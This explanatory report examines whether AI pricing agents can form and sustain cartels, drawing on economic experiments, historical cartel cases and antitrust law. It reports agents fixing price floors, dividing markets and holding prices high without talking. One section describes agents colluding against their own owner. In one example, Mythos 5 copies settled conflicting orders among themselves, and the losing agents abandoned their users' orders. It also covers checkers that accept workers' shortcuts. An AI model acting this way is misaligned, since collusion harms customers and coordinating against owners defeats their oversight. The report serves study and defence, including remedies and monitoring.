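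Firms may cross such a threshold by accident. Many reduce the randomness in a model's answers to keep prices consistent, which also makes the advice to competing firms more alike. Cao and Hu add that if the model already leans far enough towards high prices, infrequent retraining makes a return to competitive prices less likely, because a large batch of data averages out the random results that might have moved it back. The model may still occasionally recommend a low price, which would make the pattern look less suspicious. Competitive prices can also be stable in Cao and Hu's model, so the outcome may depend on the language model's initial preference. The argument assumes that sellers follow the advice and that developers train on the profits it produces.

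Similarity between agents can also work against collusion. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The agents could talk, and all settled on the same strategy. They then all betrayed each other at the same time, which ruined their scores.

### Most of what is reported is not a cartel

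Tran and Yu count high prices as a cartel only if someone enforces them, which their trained agents showed that prices alone cannot reveal.

Prices may be high for reasons other than collusion. An agent may misread the market or add a fixed markup that it would charge even without a competitor. Two firms' prices can also move together because each picks its most profitable price given the other's. Of the nine prompted pricing agents that Tran and Yu tested, only GPT-5.2 punished a forced price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of its eight sessions. Several agents wrote about price wars without waging one, so what an agent writes is weak evidence of what it would do.

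The other two views look weaker by this standard. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* says that agents "enforced" their price floors, but the messages it prints as examples are appeals to stay firm and not undercut, which impose no penalty on a cheater. Sellers with equal costs may match each other's prices even when they compete, and Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were.

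This standard may be too strict, since the makers of zinc phosphate kept close to their quotas without any formal penalty. It still helps an authority choose a remedy. If agents enforce a high price, the authority has to make cheating profitable again, for instance by making it harder to detect. If the agents have misread the market, better information or a different prompt may be enough.

Unlike Tran and Yu, Keppo and colleagues count stable prices above the competitive level as collusion, because such prices harm customers whatever the reasoning behind them. Their scepticism is instead about whether these prices would last in real markets, where firms differ from each other more than the agents in most experiments do.

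They first argue that collusion depends on each firm's patience. In the worked example, a firm with a discount factor of 0.5 would fall short of the threshold of 2/3 and cheat, however patient its rival was. Each firm also needs access to data. If it cannot see its rival's past prices, it cannot reliably detect cheating, so its threat to retaliate is not credible. Keppo and colleagues tested differences in patience and data access on pairs of agents. Two patient agents with equal access to data charged 22% more than the competitive price. The premium fell to 10% when one of them was shortsighted and to 7% when one had less data. With five patient sellers, it almost disappeared.

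But pairing a large model with a smaller one left the premium at 21%, with the larger model leading on price and the smaller one following. This matters for the disagreement with Cao and Hu, who expect competing firms to use similar systems because a few developers dominate the market, train their models on much the same texts and sometimes train small models to imitate large ones. If they are right, real markets may have less of the variety that breaks up collusion. Market data cannot yet settle the question because, as Keppo and colleagues note, firms began using language models for pricing too recently to produce public data at scale.

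Neither group of sceptics claims that agents cannot collude. Tran and Yu warn that their results are not evidence that trading systems already in use are safe. They tested few of the most capable models and gave none of them tools. They also note that negotiation or longer memories might allow collusion that they did not see.

### Coordination against an agent's own owner

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes collusion from miscoordination and conflict. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to work together, and they come into conflict when their goals differ. The foundation's *New Report* (2025) describes collusion as "undesirable cooperation".

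This definition also covers two agents that work for the same company, one writing code and the other checking it, if they arrange to let faulty work through. The owner is the victim of this scheme, whereas owners of price-fixing agents profit from the collusion and may prefer not to know about it. The owner in the coding case also usually controls the agents' messages, memory and tools.

If agents readily organise by talking, the owner's best defence is to monitor or restrict their messages. *Sticky Collusion* cites a study of workplace tasks in which agents with a private channel formed coalitions at their team's expense. Anthropic describes giving three copies of one model conflicting orders about which programming language to move a piece of software into. In several runs with its model Mythos 5, the agents settled the conflict with a performance contest, and the losers abandoned their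 orders. The agents did not hide this, and it ended a destructive fight, but they put their own agreement ahead of their users' orders.

Reading messages would not help if similar agents do the same thing without talking. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. A checker that runs on the same model as the worker may accept the worker's shortcuts, even if neither intends to deceive anyone. An owner worried about this would do better to use models from different developers than to search the logs for signs of collusion.

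The sceptics' argument suggests another defence, which is to check whether agents punish a partner that leaves the scheme. If they do not, the owner may be able to end the scheme by rewarding agents that report the others. However, a scheme against an owner may need less enforcement than a price cartel, because a worker and a checker may both gain nothing by returning to honest work, while a seller can always gain by undercutting its partners. Habit can also keep such a scheme going without any reward, as it did in *Sticky Collusion*.

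### The questions on which the views part

Agents that set price floors in a chat show some ability to reach agreements. A harder test is whether agents whose owners want different things can divide a market and stick to the division.

It is an open question whether AI agents need to agree with each other to keep prices high. If agents that don't communicate can hold prices well above the competitive level even when they differ in patience, data and design, policing their messages will achieve little. If they can do this only when competing against near-copies of themselves, the danger depends on how many competitors use the same model.

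The debate is about whether AI agents can verify compliance, compensate one another and punish cheating. To verify compliance, members of many human cartels had to rely on each other's sales reports, whereas Ezrachi and Stucke assume that everyone can see prices. Compensation has received the least attention, although several of those cartels used it. The evidence conflicts most directly on punishment, which Fish and colleagues infer from the way prices move together. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent that optimized only for its current profit.

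It is unclear whether AI agents can keep a collusive arrangement hidden and intact. They do not need to meet in person, but their owners may keep complete records of what they write. New competitors, replacement models or changed instructions from owners could also end the arrangement, even if no authority discovers it.

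## Reaching an agreement on prices and shares

The members of a cartel must agree on what to charge and how much each will sell. Harrington found little sign that members disagreed about price, but they argued far more over discounts and shares, sometimes for years. AI agents have so far shown much the same pattern, though the experiments mostly haven't required them to handle the difficult negotiations.

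### What the members had to settle

Many cartels agreed on two prices. In October 1991 the makers of vitamin B2 set a target of 117 marks for the grade for human consumption and a floor of 112. The case records contain no explanation of the difference. Harrington guesses that the target was the highest price members thought buyers would pay, while a sale below the floor counted as cheating. Some cartels also made exceptions for powerful buyers. The citric acid producers abolished discounts but let their five largest customers have up to 3% off, because they thought it unrealistic to expect those customers to pay the list price.

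An agreed price does little to limit competition if members can still attract customers by giving something else away. The makers of industrial gases therefore also set minimum charges for transport and for renting gas cylinders. The auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's agreed on commission rates, and also on the loans and guarantees they would offer sellers and the credit they would give dealers.

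Products that come in many varieties cause a further problem. The members of the electrical and mechanical carbon cartel made carbon brushes, which carry current to the moving parts of electric motors, in more shapes and sizes than they could discuss one by one. They agreed on a formula instead:

price = (material + fittings + extras) × currency coefficient × quantity coefficient

Each company's internal price list had a table that gave a figure for the material, based on the type of carbon and its volume in cubic centimetres. The figure for fittings depended on the brush's cross-section, and there were set charges for extras such as screws, springs and grooves. The sum was a relative value, which the members called the "bareme price". They multiplied it by two coefficients, one to convert it into local currency and one to give a discount for large orders. As an invented example, a brush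 with figures of 40 for material, 12 for fittings and 8 for a spring has a bareme price of 60. With a currency coefficient of 0.5 and a quantity coefficient of 0.9, every member quotes 27, even if none of them has ever made that brush.

The formula did not cover technically new designs, so a member with one had to tell the others before quoting a price for it. Members also found it hard to charge uniform prices to large customers who bought in several countries. In 1996 one member, SGL, proposed that the company with the largest share of such a customer's purchases should lead on price, and that the others should follow its advice before quoting.

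Members shared out the market by quota, territory or customer, and some cartels combined all three. To set quotas, they usually estimated total demand, subtracted what outsiders would sell and divided the rest according to past sales. The choline chloride producers also divided territories. By mid-1993, the North American companies were to leave Western Europe and the European companies were to leave North America. A few cartels agreed to change the shares over time. In 1992, the two makers of beta carotene agreed to raise BASF's share from 21% to 30%, by one percentage point a year.

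### The heating pipe cartel

District heating pipes carry hot water from a central plant to buildings. Buyers put many projects out to tender, so the cartel had to decide who would win each contract. According to the European Commission's decision, the cartel began with four producers based in Denmark, one of which belonged to the engineering group ABB. At the end of 1990 they agreed to raise Danish prices by 10 to 12% in two steps, and by January 1991 they had set quotas. Their sales managers kept a database of projects and customers on a laptop and chose a "favourite" for each contract, usually the customer's existing supplier. The favourite told the others what it would bid, and they bid higher.

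Agreement was much harder to reach in Germany. In October 1991 the four companies and two German producers agreed to raise list prices there by about 6%. They confirmed the increase in December, but German prices stayed low because each producer wanted a larger share of the market. By November 1992 the three Danish producers other than ABB were together demanding 40% of the German market. The six companies then had Swiss accountants audit everyone's 1992 sales, and in August 1993 they settled on quotas close to those figures, which gave the three about 33%. They also worked out fines for exceeding a quota. But one of the three, Løgstør, refused to sign, and the others would not go ahead without a signed agreement. Prices in the main markets fell by 20% within a few months.

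The losses from this price war and the arrival of new managing directors at many of the companies made a settlement possible. In the autumn of 1994 the producers agreed on quotas for all of Europe, three years after they first agreed on a price for Germany. The chairmen and managing directors, who met as the "directors' club", set each company's quota in each country. "Contact groups" of local sales managers then assigned individual contracts to fit the quotas. The German group tracked 1,400 to 1,500 projects a year and by January 1995 was meeting almost every week.

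Most of the companies wanted to persuade the Commission that the cartel had been shorter than the Commission alleged, so they had a reason to stress how badly the early talks had gone. But the Commission, which treated the cartel as continuous, also accepted that German prices had stayed low for much of this time. ABB said the producers had realised that price increases would always fail unless they agreed on shares. The lysine producers had learned the same thing earlier in 1993.

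Software could probably do most of a contact group's work today, since that work consisted of keeping lists, comparing bids and matching contracts to quotas. Applying the carbon cartel's formula would be even easier. The directors' club, by contrast, had to get companies to accept less than they wanted.

### How much talking helps people

Laboratory experiments can show what sellers achieve without talking, which the case records cannot. *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared simulated markets in which people set prices with and without the chance to communicate. Talking raised profits whatever the number of firms, but most in medium-sized markets. A likely reason is that two firms can often keep prices high without talking, while a large group struggles even when it can talk. The groups also continued to collude successfully after they could no longer communicate.

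The kind of information people can exchange also affects prices. In economics, "hard" information is what the listener can verify, such as audited sales, and "soft" information is what the listener has to take on trust, such as a promise. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thoni, 2020) reports a market-sharing experiment in which hard information raised prices only slightly and soft information raised them substantially. A chat channel between AI agents is well suited to exchanging soft information such as promises.

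### Agents that agree on a price

In Anthropic's pricing game of August 2026, between three and eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit, and those with a private channel had agreed on price floors by round 3. They all paid the same wholesale price, and one agent used this as an argument in the first round, writing that "wholesale is 10 for all of us". When costs are equal, a floor that suits one seller suits the others, so there is little to negotiate. The same agent also offered to divide up niches, but Anthropic describes no resulting agreement. Anthropic does not say how high the floors were, so the game is better evidence that agents will propose a cartel than that they would run a profitable one.

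*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* tested more models in auctions where three sellers and three buyers traded through sealed bids for eight rounds. The instructions described an optional chat, similar to WhatsApp, and gave no hint of what to write. OpenAI's model o3 then read the logs and rated how illegal the agents' conduct was on a scale of 10. Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75% of its games, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39%, GPT-4o in 23% and Grok 3 Beta in 19%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the gaps between them are large enough that the choice of model probably matters as much as whether the agents can chat.

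The percentages are a poor measure of how often the sellers formed a cartel, because o3 also counted deals between a seller and a buyer. It gave Grok 3 Beta a 9 for repeatedly arranging to trade with one buyer at a fixed price. In games where sellers could not message each other, o3 gave a 10 to a DeepSeek agent that told a buyer exactly what to bid so they could "undercut others". That may break the rules of an auction, but sellers form cartels to avoid undercutting each other. Other messages did restrict competition between sellers. One GPT-4o agent proposed that it ask for 70 and win the trade while its rival asked for 71, and that they swap places in the next round.

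#### Higher prices without higher profits

Agrawal and colleagues measured what such agreements were worth. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, could each trade one lot of metal per round for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 to every seller and 100 to every buyer, so the competitive price was 90. In most conditions, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers.

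| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages and an overseer | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | 96.16 | 450 |

Sellers that could talk asked for more than the competitive price, and their asking prices grew more alike during a session. But they traded at only about the competitive price, and they seem to have sold much less. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests that they sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots, compared with about 79 for sellers that could not talk. Under pressure from the chief executive, the figure falls to about 23. These are rough estimates, with only ten sessions with messages and ten without, but they suggest that the sellers had agreed on a price without working out whether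 buyers would pay it.

The model made some difference here too. Sellers using GPT-4.1 coordinated more and traded at an average price of 91.44. Those using Claude 3.7 Sonnet were more willing to compromise with buyers and traded at an average of 88.63. A mixed group averaged 89.37 and earned slightly more than either of the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Weaker models may fail to identify what to agree on. Tran and Yu let pairs of simulated traders send each other messages of up to 30 words. The traders could raise their joint profit by keeping their orders small. A language model checked 300 messages from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and classified 71% as proposing or mentioning acting together. But 44% proposed trading more, and only 25% proposed trading less, mostly when the asset was worth nothing and there was no reason to trade anyway. Counting messages that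 contain words such as "together" would therefore greatly exaggerate how much these agents colluded.

### Agents that divide a market

In the best-known experiment on dividing a market, the agents had no way to communicate. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two firms choose how much of two products to make. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity on sale. One firm could make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and the other firm had the opposite costs. The agents played for 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only seller of the product it made more cheaply. Consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to about 73% of its competitive level. GPT-4.1 agents divided the market even when the two costs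 were 49 and 50.

These figures show why the division held. If the firms compete in both products, each earns about 1,444 per round. If each keeps to its cheaper product, it sells 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800. A firm that started selling its rival's product again would gain at most 200 in the first round. By the formula from the earlier worked example, it does better to stay out if its discount factor meets the low threshold of 200/556, or 0.36.

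The arrangement was also easy to find. The two firms were symmetric, so each had an obvious product to keep and both gained equally. The prompt helped by telling the agents that making little or none of a product could be justified when its cost was high. Lin and colleagues write that the agents never returned to a market they had left, and infer that the agents feared retaliation. However, in one of the notes they print, a Claude agent considers returning because its rival's smaller output had made it profitable to do so.

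To see what the experiment left out, suppose the costs were slightly different, so that one firm could make each product for 40 and the other could make each for 50.

| Profit per round | Firms compete in both products | Each firm takes one product |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored costs: each firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| One-sided costs: cheaper firm | 2,178 | 1,800 |
| One-sided costs: dearer firm | 711 | 1,250 |

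When one firm has lower costs than the other, it loses 378 per round if each firm takes one product, so it would refuse that split. The higher-cost firm gains 539, so it could pay its rival any amount between 378 and 539 to accept, and both would be better off. But they would have to agree on the amount, or find an uneven division of the market that suits them both. ADM and Ajinomoto spent most of 1993 on a dispute of this kind over lysine quotas, but the agents in Lin's market never faced one.

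#### Newer tests with unequal agents

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, repeated Lin's experiment with newer models and paired models from different developers. They rated half of the runs without any rule or penalty as severe collusion. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, notes that the mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs that shared a model. Dividing a market therefore does not seem to depend on both agents using the same model.

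Lee's experiment shows how unevenly agents can share the gains when nobody negotiates. Four firms with equal costs set prices without communicating, each run by one of four cheap models from different developers. In mixed markets, DeepSeek agents captured the most profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT agents. Gemini did the most to raise the price, but it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek because they priced a few cents below it. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. A company in Gemini's position would probably have demanded a larger share, as Sewon did in the lysine cartel. Gemini's passivity avoided conflict, but it is little evidence that agents can bargain.

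*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) describes a market closer to a real industry, with five firms that have different costs and starting shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. The agents still colluded tacitly, with markedly uneven results, and a market of six unequal firms behaved in much the same way. Unequal costs alone do not stop agents from restricting competition, but these agents were not bargaining over quotas either.

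No published experiment seems to have tested whether agents in clearly unequal positions can negotiate shares when given a channel to communicate. The closest test is the auctions in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, where sellers' costs were private and could differ. o3 noted that one agent told another seller to sit out when a trade would be unprofitable. But the published results compare models and do not compare sellers with larger and smaller cost differences.

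Some evidence from outside markets suggests that the newest models might do better. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting orders to rewrite the same software, so only one could get its way. Agents running on Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. However, many of the truces involved asking a human to step in, which a cartel could not do. An agent may also find it easier to abandon a programming language than to give up profit that its owner measures every month.

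### Whether the experiments made it too easy

Nearly all the agents that negotiated were given a communication channel and told to make money. Agrawal and colleagues themselves expected capable models to take the channel as "an implicit nudge" towards collusion. The auction instructions may have pushed agents further by telling them that they were purely execution algorithms and that another system handled risk checks. An agent could reasonably conclude from this that it was not responsible for obeying the law.

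This objection is stronger against claims about how often agents will collude than against claims about what they can do. Ordinary trading requires a channel and a profit goal, so a price agreement that nobody asked for still counts as unaided. Laboratory studies of human collusion also give participants a channel and a reward for profit. Anthropic's agents matched prices even without direct channels.

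None of these experiments tests whether agents could make the first contact by themselves. In the laboratory, every seller knows who its rivals are, and its rivals all read its messages. An agent that sets prices for a shop would have to find out whether a competitor uses an agent, how to reach that agent and whether it has authority over prices. Its message might instead reach an employee who reports it. The heating pipe producers had a trade association and a retired executive to arrange their meetings.

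The profit goal matters more, because an owner can easily add a rule against collusion. The evidence on whether such a rule works is contradictory. When Keppo and colleagues explicitly told two patient agents not to collude, the agents stopped colluding but set prices 29% below the competitive level, which few owners would accept. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wrote a ban into the prompt, it brought no reliable improvement. The share of severe cases fell from 50% to 5.6% only when they added an outside system that looked for signs of coordination and imposed penalties.

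The two experiments used different models and different markets, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. It may also be easier to obey a ban on collusion when setting a price than when choosing what to produce. An agent told not to collude can charge less, but it may treat dropping an unprofitable product as ordinary business rather than as dividing a market. If so, a ban would be least effective against market division, the part of an agreement that human cartels found hardest to reach.

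In the laboratory study *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, human participants talked less openly about fixing prices when they could be punished for it, and prices were lower when they talked less explicitly. The overseer in Agrawal's study, however, made almost no difference to prices once the chief executive applied pressure, so a company's compliance rule may fail if it conflicts with the company's sales targets.

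### How far agents can reach an agreement

Agreeing on a common price is graded *done uninstructed in experiments*. Models from several developers have proposed and accepted price floors when their instructions mentioned only profit. Dividing a market between two firms with mirrored costs gets the same grade, although the hint in Lin's prompt weakens that result. Negotiating shares among members with unequal costs or capacity is graded *not shown*.

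On price, this favours the view that agents can already organise a cartel. They reached agreements with almost no effort and without meetings, a trade association or a go-between. On shares, the evidence better supports the view that agents need very little organisation, because the agents that divided a market did so without communicating. Sceptics can fairly point out that the agents that talked in Agrawal's market did not earn more than the silent ones. For now, the markets most at risk from an agreement between agents are probably those where a few sellers have similar costs and none is trying to take market share from the others.

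## Keeping prices high without an agreement

Lin and colleagues' agents divided a market without exchanging any messages. If agents can also keep prices high this way, they can avoid the conversations that exposed human cartels to prosecution.

### Why parallel high prices are usually legal

Cartel law prohibits agreements between firms. The US Sherman Act applies to contracts, combinations and conspiracies, while the EU's Article 101 applies to agreements and to "concerted practices", a looser term that still requires some contact. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can charge the same high price without breaking either rule if each only reads the other's sign. A court would also find it hard to order them to stop, because it could hardly forbid sellers to take their rivals' prices into account, which competing sellers do too.

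This gap mattered less when people set prices, because they seemed to need to talk to keep prices high. Harrington inferred this from how often cartel members met despite the legal risk, but his sample cannot show how often silent collusion works. The European Commission could only win cases against firms that had been in contact, so firms that kept prices high by watching each other would not be in his data. The meetings do show what members could not settle by watching prices, which was mostly each member's share.

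When algorithms set prices, an authority may find neither an agreement nor a person who intended one. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein, who warns that collusion "may be very difficult to prosecute" when software learns it by itself, since firms may not know what strategy their algorithm has learned. A seller could ask its model beforehand and still get no warning. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not.

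American courts have already dealt with a related practice, in which competitors take advice from the same pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, the Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed such software. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, in *algorithmic price fixing*, thinks the court was wrong and prefers the Justice Department's stricter approach. He points out that the hotels did not have to follow the software's recommendations but did so most of the time. California recently amended its law to ban anyone from distributing a common pricing algorithm if they coerce others into adopting its prices, and Hovenkamp believes this would have changed the result. The amendment would probably not cover competitors that all happen to ask the same general-purpose language model for advice, because nobody coerces them into following it.

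### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and co-authors showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without any instruction to do so. The programs used Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it could charge. In this study, a situation was the pair of prices the two firms charged in the previous period. Each entry in the table is an estimate of the profit that price will eventually bring in that situation.

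After every period, the program calculates a new estimate for the entry it used by adding the profit it has just earned to the discounted value of the best entry in its new situation. It then moves the entry part of the way towards that estimate. In the version that Keppo and colleagues built, it moves 15% of the way, so an entry of 20 with a new estimate of 30 becomes 21.5. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but it sometimes picks a price at random to test it, and does this less often as it learns.

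Two such programs needed hundreds of thousands or millions of periods to reach high prices. A shop that changed its prices once a day would take 274 years to complete 100,000 periods. In a 2022 critique summarised by Cao and Hu, Den Boer and co-authors argued that no company plans that far ahead, and that competing companies would first have to choose the same kind of algorithm by chance.

German petrol stations provide some evidence from a real market. According to a 2024 study by Assad and co-authors, which Cao and Hu cite, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed and both had adopted pricing software. Lee adds that margins did not rise when only one had adopted it. It remains unclear whether the software learned to keep prices high or its makers designed it to, so the study does not show whether programs collude without human help.

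### Language models with a profit goal

Language models do not need the long training period. Fish and colleagues tested them in the market Calvano and co-authors had used, where two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price is 1.47 and the cartel price is 1.92. In each of 300 periods, two GPT-4 agents set their prices, and each then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Each prompt contained up to 100 periods of this history and the notes the agent had written for itself in the previous period. The agents did not know how sales depended on price, or that their competitor was also a program.

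The researchers compared two prompts. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. One added only that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned "risky or aggressive options" and said that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor.

In 21 runs with each prompt, prices rose above the competitive level. With the aggressive prompt they averaged about 1.69, roughly halfway between the competitive and cartel prices. With the other prompt they were higher, sometimes above 1.92, and profits came close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked agents that had not received the hint about undercutting whether a lower price would sell more, they consistently said yes, so the hint did not work by giving the agents new information.

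The agents' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set its price again. It charged 0.039 more on average, and 0.038 less when the sentence favoured undercutting instead. The notes therefore influence prices, but both changes are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and the cartel price. Each change was measured over a single period, though, and the effects might add up over many.

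An owner could not easily have predicted these effects from the wording. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer profit now to profit later, which should make a cartel harder to sustain, the average price hardly changed (1.685 instead of 1.689). The agents mentioned price wars in their notes 1.7 times as often as before, perhaps because the instruction had drawn their attention to the future. Cao and Hu cite an experiment by Robinson and Burden in which language models cooperated 98% of the time when a game was described as a real business situation, and 37% of the time when it was described abstractly. The language of the prompt may also matter. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) found that two agents kept prices above the competitive level without being told to, but that the outcome differed between English and Portuguese.

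#### Whether better models compete harder

In a test by the consultancy Keystone, however, two agents running on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached the competitive price within 500 to 700 periods, while agents running on GPT-4o sometimes had not reached it after 3,000. Keystone suggests that smarter models react faster to each other and so compete more.

Later results do not support this as a general rule. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. With the prompt that had produced the higher prices, the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the cartel price. That is lower than in the most extreme GPT-4 runs but still far above the competitive price.

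The length of the runs may explain part of the disagreement. Fish and colleagues stopped after 300 periods, and Keppo and colleagues ended a run once the firms' prices had stayed close together for 100 periods. Neither group would have seen prices fall after 500 periods. But for a shop that changes its prices daily, 300 periods is about ten months, and high prices that lasted only that long would still cost customers a lot of money.

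### What the agents can see

Agents that cannot talk must learn about each other from the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested how much this depends on the information an owner gives its agent. They began with a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Competition there should push the price down to about cost, and most of the conventional learning programs they tried eventually reached that price.

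When language-model agents were set up much like those of Fish and colleagues, their customers received only 15% of the total gains from trade. Customers received 95% in a different setup, where the agents saw summaries of their own results instead of the full history and did not see their rival's prices. These agents also chose a set of prices with a probability for each, and revised it only every 25 or 50 periods.

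The researchers tested each of these changes separately in the market of Calvano and co-authors, with five runs per version. Neither limiting the agents to a fixed list of prices nor having them choose probabilities made much difference. Hiding the rival's prices removed about half of the price increase, as did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both lowered prices further, and the complete second setup left only 13% of the increase. These figures are rough because individual runs varied a lot, but they suggest that agents who can see each other's prices can do much of what human cartels needed meetings to do.

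In Anthropic's pricing game, sellers matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. This supports the same conclusion, but identical prices are weak evidence of collusion. In Lee's experiment with four sellers, most markets where prices settled ended with all four identical to the cent. The shared price was near the competitive level in some of these markets, near the cartel price in others, and in a few so high that every seller earned less than it would have by competing.

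Hiding prices does not always help customers either. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, an agent could not see its rival's price. The rival was charging even more than the agent, so the agent's product kept selling at high prices. The agent noticed these sales and gradually raised its price. By the end the market price averaged 0.26, well below the permitted maximum of 0.36 but more than twice the competitive level of about 0.11. In another run, the rival was a simple rule that raised its price a little after every sale and lowered it after every period without one. The agent began matching this price in period 3, so both sellers kept making sales and the rule kept raising its price. Both prices reached the maximum in period 21 and stayed there. These are single runs, but the second suggests that an agent may be able to lead a much simpler program into high prices.

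### When two sellers use the same model

Cao and Hu's mathematical model describes a different route to high prices, in which two sellers follow the advice of one language model and its developer retrains it on the results. The mathematical model has two parameters. The propensity, θ, is the probability that the language model favours the high price in a given period. This leaning is the same for both sellers because they use the same language model. The output fidelity, ρ, is the probability that the advice a seller receives matches this leaning. It ranges from 0.5, where the advice is random, to 1, where it always matches. Mismatches occur at random and independently for each seller. If a seller sometimes ignores the advice, the effect is the same as lower fidelity.

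The probability that both sellers receive the advice to charge the high price is

θρ² + (1 − θ)(1 − ρ)².

The first term is for when the model favours the high price and both sellers receive that advice. The second is for when the model favours the low price but both sellers happen to be advised to set the high one. The two sellers receive different advice with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ).

Suppose θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.9. Both sellers then charge the high price 41% of the time, both charge the low price 41% of the time, and they differ in the remaining 18%. With the profits from the earlier example (3 each at the high price, 2 each at the low price, and 3.5 against 1.5 when they differ), a seller earns 2.73 on average when it charges the high price and 2.27 when it charges the low price. Retraining therefore pushes the language model towards high prices. The gain from undercutting doesn't show up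 in the data because a seller that charges the high price usually faces a rival that does too, and retraining attributes the profit from the rival's high price to the seller's own price.

High prices can last only if fidelity exceeds a threshold:

ρ = ½ × (1 + √((2 − r) / r)).

The ratio r is the profit when both sellers charge the high price divided by the profit when both charge the low one. In the example r is 1.5, so the threshold is about 0.79. At that fidelity, the two sellers receive the same advice two thirds of the time, which matches the condition derived earlier. If high prices raised profits by only 10%, the threshold would be about 0.95.

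Below the threshold, the language model always ends up recommending low prices. Above it, the outcome depends on where the propensity starts. At a fidelity of 0.8, the propensity must start above one third to settle at two thirds. At 0.9, it must start above only about 0.08 to settle at 0.92. It doesn't reach 1 because a seller that receives the low price by chance almost always undercuts a rival and earns 3.5, which makes the low price look good in the data. The model ends up recommending the high price every time only if fidelity is perfect.

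#### How realistic the retraining loop is

No experiment has tested whether training models on competing sellers' results keeps prices high. Cao and Hu argue that developers could end up training on such results, because some, such as Google and Anthropic, train on user conversations by default. But these defaults apply to consumer products, and a firm's pricing agent may run under other terms. Fish and colleagues kept their agents' queries out of the training data, so retraining cannot explain the high prices they found.

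In June 2026 Cao and Hu revised their paper as *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, dropping the word "collusion" from the title. They stress that anything that weakens the link between the model's leaning and the prices sellers charge, such as sellers using different providers or following the advice less closely, brings the market closer to competition. Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, reach a related conclusion using a mathematical model of firms that set a separate price for each customer. Customers in the model are worse off when the firms' predictions are more alike, and whether this counts as illegal collusion depends on how the predictions became similar.

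A shared model can also coordinate sellers without any retraining, by giving them the same opening price. In Lee's experiment, all 220 agents running on Google's Gemini model opened at exactly 3.00, and all 220 running on Anthropic's Claude opened at exactly 2.50. Human sellers would have needed a meeting or a well-known list price to agree so precisely. But both prices were above the cartel price in that market, which was 2.05. In four of the 20 markets where all sellers used Gemini, the price stayed at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. In their notes, the sellers called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

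### When the firms differ

If prices stay high because the agents are similar, differences between firms should bring them down. The table lists the main tests of this. The figures from Keppo and colleagues measure how far the price was above the competitive level, while Lee's measure how much of a perfect cartel's extra profit the sellers captured.

| Study | What differed | Firms alike | Firms different |
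|---|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues | Patience | 22% | 10% |
| Keppo and colleagues | Access to the rival's past prices | 22% | 7% |
| Keppo and colleagues | Size of the language model | 22% | 21% |
| Keppo and colleagues | One firm used Q-learning | 22% | 2% to 8% |
| Lee | Gemini and Claude | 72% and 79% | 92% |
| Lee | Gemini and DeepSeek | 72% and 24% | 73% |
| Lee | Claude and DeepSeek | 79% and 24% | 33% |
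| Lee | All four models, including GPT | 40% on average | 2% |

The largest declines in the first group occurred where one firm had a different aim, less information or a different kind of algorithm. Keppo and colleagues give a formula for the effect of missing data. In the earlier example, cheating brought in 8 once and cost 4 in every later period. If the rival notices a price cut only with probability *m*, the discount factor needed to sustain the high price becomes 8/(8 + 4*m*). It rises from 2/3 when the rival always notices to 0.8 when the rival notices half the time.

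The experiment also showed a simpler way for missing data to lower prices. In a typical run, the agent without data set its price at 1.60 at the start and kept it there. Its rival tried charging more, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55 to take some of the first agent's customers. This attempt at coordination failed because the first agent could not see its rival's invitation to raise the price, so the failure did not depend on anyone detecting cheating.

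#### How fragile the high prices really are

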